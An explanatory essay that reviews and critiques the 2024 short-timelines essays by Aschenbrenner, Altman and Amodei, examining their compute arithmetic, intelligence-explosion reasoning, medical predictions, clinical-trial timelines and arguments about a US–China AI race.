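# The 2024 short-timelines essays: Situational Awareness, The Intelligence Age and Machines of Loving Grace

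## What are the three essays, and how did the first reach human-level AI by 2027?

*Situational Awareness*, *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* are three essays on the future of artificial intelligence, published between June and October 2024. Their authors led, or had recently worked for, the companies building the most advanced AI systems, and they all thought AI could transform the world within years.

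Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Situational Awareness* in June. He forecast that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and that far more capable systems would follow by the end of the decade. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the much shorter *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. He predicted that "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026, would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

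A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach human level, and a short timeline puts that within about a decade. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do. Aschenbrenner's test is whether it could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all cognitive work. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write in tokens, chunks of about a word or less. Aschenbrenner based his forecast on three OpenAI models: GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023).

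OpenAI had dismissed him in April 2024 from its Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI smarter than themselves. Accounts of the reason conflict. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company fired him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information. In a podcast interview described in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he received a formal warning for sharing a memo with board members about how poorly OpenAI guarded its secrets against foreign theft. He said the company later told him that this was a major reason for firing him. According to him, the alleged leak was a document on safety and security that he had shown to outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and OpenAI objected to a line in it about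 planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. In The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company appreciated his security concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation".

Aschenbrenner also had a financial stake in the forecast. On the essay's website, he says he recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, with backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The essay helped launch the fund, which shares its name, and by 2025 he controlled more than $1.5 billion in investments, according to Fortune (2026). (The fund lost most of its value in July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports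 that he is exploring ways to rebuild it.) One contributor to *chanamessinger's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried that such a fund gains from faster progress and loses from slowing down for safety. Aschenbrenner disclosed the interest, and it doesn't affect his arithmetic, which anyone can check against public estimates. It matters more where he asks readers to trust company insiders or his own sense of what is plausible.

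### Counting the OOMs

Aschenbrenner makes his forecast in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold increase, and half an OOM is roughly a threefold increase. He counts OOMs of "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power adds one OOM, as does training with ten times as much computing power. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's opening chapter, he argues that models have improved predictably with each OOM, so anyone who can forecast the OOMs can roughly forecast what models will be able to do.

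Before extrapolating, Aschenbrenner measures the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He reads this as a 3,000- to 10,000-fold increase, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. Progress in algorithms is harder to measure because the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods. In image recognition, where the record is public, the computing needed to reach a given score fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner credits algorithms with 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, for a total gain of 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

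For the four years to the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner thinks another 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computing power are very likely, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls 3 OOMs plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more. He expects better algorithms to add 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. Together the ranges give 3 to 6 OOMs, and he settles on about 5.

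| OOMs gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 (range) | Same period at the headline rates | Same period, as the best guess requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 | 2 | 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6 | 4 | 5 |

The summary at the start of the chapter gives simpler figures of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from computing power and half an OOM a year from algorithms, which add up to 4 OOMs over four years. To reach 5 OOMs, which is ten times as much, with his best guess for algorithms, Aschenbrenner needs the full 3 OOMs of computing power, and so the $100 billion cluster. The difference matters because he predicts a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he counts as at least 4.5 OOMs, and 4 OOMs would fall short of that.

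Aschenbrenner used to spread his estimates of when AGI would arrive over many more years. He now thinks it is more likely to arrive this decade than in a later one, because the uncertainty is about how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute AGI will take, and the world is getting through OOMs at a pace it cannot sustain. Training budgets can grow from millions of dollars to perhaps a trillion only once, and chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. He expects slow progress after the early 2030s, and concedes that if the present burst does not produce AGI, it might be a long way out.

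All of this assumes enough text to train on, and *Situational Awareness* acknowledges that text may run short. Meta's Llama 3 model was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, contains only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed, and repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner writes that without a new method, models would plateau however much money companies spent, but he expects them to find one. People learn from a mathematics textbook by reading slowly, discussing it and failing at exercises, and a model might be able to do the same instead of skimming. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, started by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself millions of times.

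This is a fair argument that a way past the data wall exists, but it gives little reason to think anybody would find it by 2027. Every game of Go has a winner, which gave the program a clear measure of whether it had played well, but essays and research plans have no such measure. Besides the analogies, Aschenbrenner relies on rumours of secret research and the confidence of insiders, including Amodei, who guessed that data would not be a blocker. Aschenbrenner rightly concludes that there is "a very real chance things stall out", though this fits poorly with his unqualified statement later in the chapter that "We are on course for AGI by 2027". He gives no probability for that year in either of the two chapters that make the technical case.

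### Unhobbling

More effective compute produces a better model, but not yet one that can work as a colleague. Aschenbrenner expects the remaining progress to come from what he calls unhobbling, changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Until about 2022, language models mostly tackled hard mathematics problems like a person forced to answer with the first thing that came to mind, and they did badly. He estimates that prompting them to reason step by step improved their results on such problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would have. Training on human feedback had an even larger effect on usefulness. People rated a small model with this training as highly as a model over 100 times larger without it.

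His best evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It ran GPT-4 on a set of tasks that require a model to act on its own. The raw model scored 5%, the model with the training it had at release scored 20%, and with better training, tools and supporting software it scored nearly 40%. The underlying model was the same each time, so the abilities were in some sense already there.

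Aschenbrenner expects these gains to turn a chatbot into a worker, but he leaves them out of his count because he sees no good way to put them on the same scale. He says only that they look roughly as large as the gains from computing power or from algorithms. To do a worker's job, he says, a model would need to absorb the context of the job, as a new employee does in the first month, operate a computer, and keep working on one problem for much longer than a few minutes.

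For the last of these, he converts tokens into working time. He supposes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens and several months to millions. GPT-4 could reason coherently for hundreds of tokens, or a few minutes. Going from hundreds to millions is 4 OOMs of extra thinking. In a 2021 study of the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more thinking made up for 1 OOM less training. If that rate held for language models, the 4 OOMs would be worth about 3 OOMs of training, very roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

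The conversion from tokens to working time uses an unsourced figure of 100 tokens a minute, and critics pointed out that human thought contains much more than inner speech. That objection alone matters little, since Aschenbrenner offers the figure as a rough estimate, and a rate ten times higher or lower changes the result by one order of magnitude. A worse problem is that a token count measures how long a model ran, not how much it got done. Aschenbrenner himself notes that GPT-4 lost its way or got stuck on long runs, so a million of its tokens were nothing like a month of a person's work. The conversion shows how much labour a model would supply if each token stayed as useful as a person's, which had not yet been achieved in 2024.

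### From high-schooler to expert

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He reasons that if about 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute took the models from preschool to the end of high school, about 5 more should take them to the level of a PhD or beyond.

Part of this is well supported. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024, while forecasters and machine-learning researchers had expected far less. OpenAI found that GPT-4's results on coding problems fit a trend that held across 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computing. One can count the operations behind an OOM of computing power, and an OOM of algorithmic progress is a ratio that one can at least estimate, so some critics were wrong to dismiss the OOM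 as a made-up unit for computing power. Their complaint is stronger when applied to intelligence, because no scale places preschoolers, high-schoolers and experts at equal distances, and Aschenbrenner predicts the next jump from only one observed jump.

The grades also hide a difference in kind. A preschooler who cannot read will learn to, and some preschoolers grow up to do AI research, but GPT-2 could not learn anything, or plan what to learn, after its training ended. Critics rightly emphasized this, because the automated researcher at the top of Aschenbrenner's ladder is supposed to learn constantly from every paper and every experiment its copies run. He compares only what a child and a model can do on a given day at the bottom of the ladder, but includes the ability to improve by the top.

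Aschenbrenner answers that the raw intelligence is mostly there but the models are hobbled. This answer risks being untestable, because any failure can be counted as hobbling. METR's result shows that it is sometimes true. It is less clear that it holds for learning, and Aschenbrenner comes close to conceding this in a footnote in *Situational Awareness*. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after reading a grammar and a dictionary in its prompt, about as well as a person who had studied the same books. But developers had no equivalent way to make such learning permanent by writing it back into the model. Aschenbrenner saw this as a problem that the work on synthetic data and self-play was trying to solve. It was therefore still an open research problem, and the trend in effective compute is no basis for predicting when it would be solved.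 The count of OOMs does support a large further rise in what models can do on tasks like those already measured.

Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI also shifts. In one place it means models as smart as PhDs that can work beside people. In another, AGI will automate basically all jobs that a person could do remotely. Near the end of the chapter, where he complains that others are defining AGI downward, it means a system that could fully do his friends' jobs as AI researchers and engineers. A brilliant assistant that needs supervision meets only the first definition, and a system that automates AI research might be useless at negotiating a contract. The inconsistency does less harm to his larger argument than it might, because that argument needs only the automated researcher. But he offers no separate support for the claim about all remote jobs by 2027, and he relies on the automated researchers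 to clear whatever obstacles remain.

### The intelligence explosion

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter, begins at the point where AI can do AI research. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. Aschenbrenner's version requires a less capable system, one that can read the literature, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results. All of this happens at a computer, so the system needs no robots, and it doesn't have to be able to do every job.

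He then estimates how many such researchers there would be. By 2027 he expects tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, at about $1 an hour each. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match about 170 million people, which he rounds to 200 million. Setting aside half of the chips for experiments leaves 100 million researchers working day and night. The same chips could instead run about a million researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a human.

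Human researchers improve algorithms by about half an OOM a year, or 5 OOMs in a decade. If the new workforce sped this up tenfold, AI that already matched an expert would gain those 5 OOMs in a single year. Aschenbrenner considers a tenfold speed-up conservative, since research effort would have grown by a factor he puts at 100,000 in one place and a million in another. This speed-up leads him to expect superintelligence by the end of the decade, and he bases his case for an American lead over China on that expectation.

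Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million AI researchers depends on the same doubtful conversion of tokens into human thought. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that takes the explosion seriously, says the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. At 5,000 to one, the 100 million shrink to 20,000. That would still be far more than the few hundred researchers at a leading company in 2024, and Forethought expects the thinking time they need to fall quickly afterwards. But with perhaps fifty times as many researchers, a tenfold speed-up is no longer a conservative estimate.

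Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. As researchers use up the easy improvements, each further one takes more work, so 100 million automated researchers might only keep progress going at its old pace. Aschenbrenner agrees that improvements get harder to find, but argues that the increase in research effort would be more than enough to compensate. He estimates that algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years, while the relevant staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If a tenfold increase in effort was enough to sustain that pace, he argues, it would be a strange coincidence for a millionfold increase to be only just enough. Even if returns diminish too fast for each advance to keep speeding up the next, such a large one-off increase should still produce several orders of magnitude of progress.

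Forethought states the same question more precisely using *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in capability or efficiency for each doubling of the total research that has gone into it. Suppose AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For example, if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, *r* is below 1, and the time per doubling grows from 2 months to 3 and then 4.5. If each takes only one and a half times as much, *r* is above 1, and the time shrinks from 2 months to 1.5 and then to a little over 1. In theory, the second case would produce infinitely many doublings within 8 months, though physical limits would intervene well before that.

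For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for kinds of progress that this figure leaves out, Forethought estimates about 1 to 4 for AI software. Aschenbrenner's rough numbers, 100-fold progress from tenfold effort, imply an *r* of about 2, well within that range. But he credits the researchers with all the progress, even though computing power also grew about 100-fold over the same four years by his own trend. Some of that progress would not have happened with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range with 1 in the middle, and calls an explosion decently likely without being confident either way.

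Scarce computing power is also the bottleneck that Aschenbrenner takes most seriously. Ideas about training have to be tested, and automated researchers would have no more chips for this than human ones. He claims only that a million times as many researchers could get ten times as much out of each chip, not that they would work a million times as fast. They could run small experiments and extrapolate; the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips a few days to train. They could also check every line of code before starting a run. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding silly bugs and pointless experiments would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. If that is right, it would provide a large part of the tenfold gain, but the estimate is an opinion he gathered in conversation.

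Aschenbrenner reports a good counterargument from a friend, James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of chips. Aschenbrenner replies that they mostly worked on the wrong problems and did not know what the companies knew. Both explanations could be true. Because academics lacked both computing power and inside knowledge, we can't tell from their record which shortage held them back. An automated researcher inside a company would have the inside knowledge and be short only of computing power.

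Aschenbrenner allows for a slower start, because the last tenth of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate. In that case, AI would speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, three times or more in 2027–28 and ten times in 2028–29. Forethought's less explosive case is slower again. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, compared with the 5 that Aschenbrenner expects.

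## What did Altman and Amodei predict, and how good were their reasons?

Aschenbrenner took two long chapters to argue that superintelligence could arrive this decade, while Altman (2024) makes his case in a few sentences of *The Intelligence Age*. He writes that deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) worked, that it got predictably better with scale, and that people devoted more and more resources to it. He acknowledges that many details remain, but writes that "we will solve the remaining problems". He therefore thinks superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days", though it may take longer.

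Altman predicts that AI assistants will soon coordinate people's medical care, that children will have virtual tutors in any subject, and that eventually everyone could have a team of virtual experts. He also predicts that people will eventually fix the climate, found a space colony and discover all of physics. He expects labour markets to change but does not fear that people will run out of things to do.

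Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on 23 September 2024. From then, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, thought that anything short of 10,000 days might count as "a few thousand", which would extend the forecast to February 2052. For comparison, Wheeler (2024) wrote that OpenAI had introduced GPT-1, its first large language model, about two thousand days earlier, though the actual figure is closer to 2,300.

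If there is no superintelligence by the middle of 2038, the phrase will have been wrong on most ordinary readings, but Altman could still point to "possible" and "may take longer". His reason is easier to test than his date. It would fail if much larger training runs stopped producing better models. Even steady improvement would not support the date, though, because he never says how much improvement superintelligence would take. (He has since been more specific. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the cognitive capacity inside data centres could exceed human capacity outside them by late 2028.)

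Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) found the essay enthusiastic but short on specifics, and noted that OpenAI was reportedly about to raise around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion. Siegler suspected that Altman had also timed it for the United Nations General Assembly, because Altman asks in it for more chips and energy, which companies cannot supply without governments. Losey pointed out in *Can AI Really Save the Future?* that Altman is a big investor in nuclear energy, so he would also gain personally. Altman's several reasons to sound confident that month don't make the forecast wrong, but readers have little except his word to go on.

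### Amodei's powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says even less about why powerful AI would come soon. He thinks it could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He sets the question aside, assumes it comes reasonably soon, and asks what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after that. His 2026 date is therefore a guess without an argument, and his predictions about medicine can't be proved wrong until powerful AI exists and that period begins. At one point he puts the results 7 to 12 years away on an aggressive timeline, which means between 2031 and 2036.

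Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of hype. He instead uses "powerful AI", which he defines as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can use text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet as a remote worker would. It can spend hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

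Amodei's definition sets a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's. A system that automated AI research but couldn't write good novels would meet only Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI. The parts of Amodei's definition could also be met at different times, so people could disagree for years about whether the period his predictions cover has begun.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return on a worker or machine is the extra output from adding one more while everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence. He asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and he lists five things that could run short once intelligence is plentiful.

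- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
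- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that already work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Some of these limits loosen with time. A clever enough researcher might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help to design a better system of clinical trials. Amodei therefore rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days. He also rejects the opposite worry, which he credits to the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias, that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. (He doubts that either man fully believes it.)

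This is a useful way to think about the problem, and more careful than anything in Altman's essay. But it doesn't produce a number, so Amodei relies on his own judgement of each field to get one. That judgement deserves the most weight in biology, where he used to work.

### The compressed 21st century

Amodei argues that 50 to 100 years of medical progress could fit into 5 to 10. He starts from the claim that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, genome sequencing and better microscopes.

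He then argues that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. And successful projects are often small ones that nobody thought promising. If talent is the limit, millions of virtual biologists could raise the rate tenfold or more, especially as most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

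However, some work has to happen in sequence and each experiment takes time, so Amodei doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because that would need more work in parallel rather than faster experiments.

The evidence for the tenfold figure is suggestive at best. Scientists who make several great discoveries may have better laboratories as well as better ideas, and a discovery that looks overdue may have been waiting for data. Fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 also requires the rest of biology to speed up along with the major discoveries. If the major discoveries account for half of progress and their rate rises tenfold while the other half continues at its old pace, progress as a whole speeds up only 5.5 times, and 5 to 10 years bring about 27 to 55 years' worth. Amodei thinks the rest would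 mostly speed up too, because it follows from the major discoveries, but slow experiments and clinical trials matter most there.

He then lists what a compressed century might include, such as prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He says he used no rigorous method to make the list. Some of his predictions go further than the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years.

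Amodei's prediction that lifespans will double to 150 is weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, but mostly because fewer children died. He acknowledges this and trusts the trend anyway, though a fall in child deaths is very little evidence about whether anyone can slow ageing.

### Slow experiments and slow trials

The most direct reply from biology came within weeks, in McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*. McCarty liked Amodei's vision but thought he had mostly passed over the tools that research needs first. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day. Biologists cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, and hundreds of genes have unknown functions even in *E. coli*, the most studied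 microbe. McCarty argues that an AI could not fill these gaps by reasoning alone, because nobody has collected the data.

Amodei's essay already grants that experiments are slow and data are poor. But he argues that powerful AI would do everything a biologist does, not only analyse data. It would invent new tools and tell people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students. He and McCarty therefore disagree less than it first appears. Both think better tools drive progress, but McCarty wants biologists to build them now so that AI becomes useful, while Amodei expects AI to build them.

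McCarty has the stronger argument on laboratory work. He quotes Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory in London took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish. Until robots can do that, the geniuses in the datacentre will need people to carry out their experiments, and McCarty counts a little over 500,000 life-science researchers in the United States. A million virtual professors would not give those researchers more time, so a tenfold gain would have to come from choosing much better experiments, or from tools and automation that make each one much faster.

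New drugs must then go through clinical trials, which take nearly 7.5 years on average according to OpenAI. At that pace, a drug that entered trials three years after powerful AI arrived would finish them after Amodei's ten-year period had ended. He expects trials to take about one year per drug. He argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to detect so small a benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

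In 2026, after Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview, the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo objected that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she gives the example of osteoporosis, a bone disease. Tests on rats predict the human response to osteoporosis drugs unusually well, and 83.7% of the large final-stage trials succeed, against 57.8% for all diseases. But few patients break a bone in a given year, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

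I think Teslo is right about osteoporosis and too quick to dismiss Amodei's point.

Her example shows that trials can be slow even when a drug predictably works, but Amodei is talking about drugs that work far better than today's, which can be tested on far fewer patients. Suppose 2% of patients break a bone each year. Showing in one year that a drug cuts this by a fifth would take about 35,000 patients. If the drug prevented every fracture, 1,000 would be enough, because about ten people in the untreated half would break a bone and nobody in the treated half would.

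Amodei's argument is weakest for diseases that develop over decades. Even if a drug against ageing worked perfectly, a trial could not quickly show that it prevents deaths. He hopes for biomarkers, measurements that change early and reliably predict later health. Teslo wants these too, but notes that it took a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as a biomarker for osteoporosis trials. Scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process caused the delay, even though the science was ready. Some ways to speed up trials don't need AI. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator, and people in the industry told Teslo that this process is about twice as fast as in the United States.

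One reader replied on the site of Teslo's publisher, Asimov Press, that the slowness of today's trials hardly matters in a scenario with a century of scientific progress, which might include accurate simulations or laboratory-grown organs for testing drugs. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the speed of that progress is in dispute. Teslo also argues that AI needs plentiful data from human patients to predict how they will respond to drugs, and those data come from trials. Progress could therefore be much slower in the first few years after powerful AI arrives than in later ones.

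### Beyond biology

Amodei applies the same reasoning to neuroscience with nearly the same confidence. He guesses that most mental illness can be cured through new drugs, better tools for measuring and stimulating neurons, and lessons from studying artificial neural networks. He is less sure about conditions that involve the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy.

Amodei is more doubtful about poverty, because intelligence can't fix corruption and weak institutions as easily as it might cure a disease. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and notes that people generally use new medicines once they exist. McCarty's example of flood-resistant rice shows that a technology can work and still not reach the people who need it. Many farmers in South Asia could not get the seeds at first because others refused to trade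 with members of certain castes or communities.

Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economy grows by 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late 20th century. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. If income per person grew by 20% a year from his starting figure of $2,000, it would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's was about $13,000 in 2024, so catching up would take about ten years. Doing it in five would require growth of about 45% a year. But Amodei's 20% is growth in the whole economy. With the population growing by about 2.5% a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

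On peace and government, Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, so he wants a coalition of democracies to take the lead. He is least definite about work. As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects people to stay employed doing the other 10% and to become more productive. He thinks AI will eventually be so cheap and capable that people will no longer be needed even for that, and society will need a different kind of economy. He mentions a universal basic income as perhaps a small part of the answer, and admits he doesn't have the rest.

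### Too tame, or too convenient?

Some readers who expect an intelligence explosion found Amodei's predictions too tame. His geniuses stay at roughly the same level for 5 to 10 years, although a million of them could presumably build something much smarter, as well as robots to run experiments faster. In one footnote, he agrees that AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but expects the other limits to weaken the effect. In another, he tells people who find his predictions tame to "touch grass", and adds that society could hardly absorb faster change without extreme turbulence.

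The first footnote makes a real argument, but it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that intelligence gradually finds ways around the limits, since a much greater intelligence should find them sooner. The second footnote explains why a slower pace would be better but gives no reason to expect one.

Other critics distrusted the essay because Amodei has an AI company to finance. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* mentions cynics who dismissed it as a sales pitch, and disagrees with them. Amodei anticipated this criticism, writing that he had avoided the subject partly because AI companies that advertise the benefits of AI can sound like propagandists. Unlike Altman, he also spends much of the essay on what AI cannot speed up. He deliberately left out most of the risks and returned to them in a January 2026 sequel, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes.

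Amodei still has a commercial interest in his predictions, including those about medicine. Anthropic now promotes its Claude models to the drug industry, though its claims are more modest than the essay's. At a demonstration that R&D World covered, the company's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with regulators on its own. He recommended using it to draft trial protocols, which he said would save weeks.

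## Why did the essays want democracies to win an AI race, and what did critics reply?

Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI first. Aschenbrenner had reached the same conclusion four months earlier, for more military reasons. He argues that the first country with superintelligence could defeat all the others, and that China could be that country. He thinks a treaty would collapse, so the United States must stay far enough ahead to have time to make the technology safe. In his view, only the government can organise that.

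### Would superintelligence win wars?

Aschenbrenner's main example in *Situational Awareness* is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided munitions, tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

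Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, each year of lead is worth more than ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would reproduce the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained soldiers to use them. A country two years ahead in designs would still have to manufacture the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this quickly, so his argument depends on fast progress in robotics as well as in AI. He also thinks a lead of months might be enough, because superhuman hackers could shut down an opponent's forces without new hardware.

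He thinks the advantage would probably defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and factories could make thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Some readers doubted the drones, because a machine that small can't carry enough battery to do much. A first strike would also have to succeed almost completely, without any rehearsal against the real target, because a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities.

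Amodei makes a more careful claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 sequel to his essay. He isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would hold against a "country of geniuses", and he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. This is easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's prediction. It justifies precautions, but it doesn't show that the leader in AI would dominate everyone else.

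Other critics pointed to Afghanistan. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of the Afghan one, and the United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war, yet the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Countries usually fight for limited aims and commit limited resources, so the better-armed side often withdraws. That is a good reason to doubt that a lead in AI would let Washington dictate terms to the world. It is less reassuring about a dictatorship, because Aschenbrenner expects machines to police the population. A ruler whose robot police and soldiers obeyed only him would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt, and his regime could last indefinitely. Aschenbrenner trusts democracies because they can correct their mistakes, not because he thinks Americans have the right values. He says he doesn't know what the right values are.

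### Can China keep up?

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models at best matched second-tier American ones. He thought China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He expected electric power, not chips, to limit the largest clusters. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Huawei's chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, but he thought China could afford that. He acknowledged that nobody knew how many such chips China could make.

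So far, the supply of chips has held China back more than the supply of power. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

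Nobody can work out national totals from two sites, and Chinese companies do a lot with the chips they have. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and are only months behind the strongest American models. The Chinese company DeepSeek said that month that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. But answering users demands less of a chip than training a leading model.

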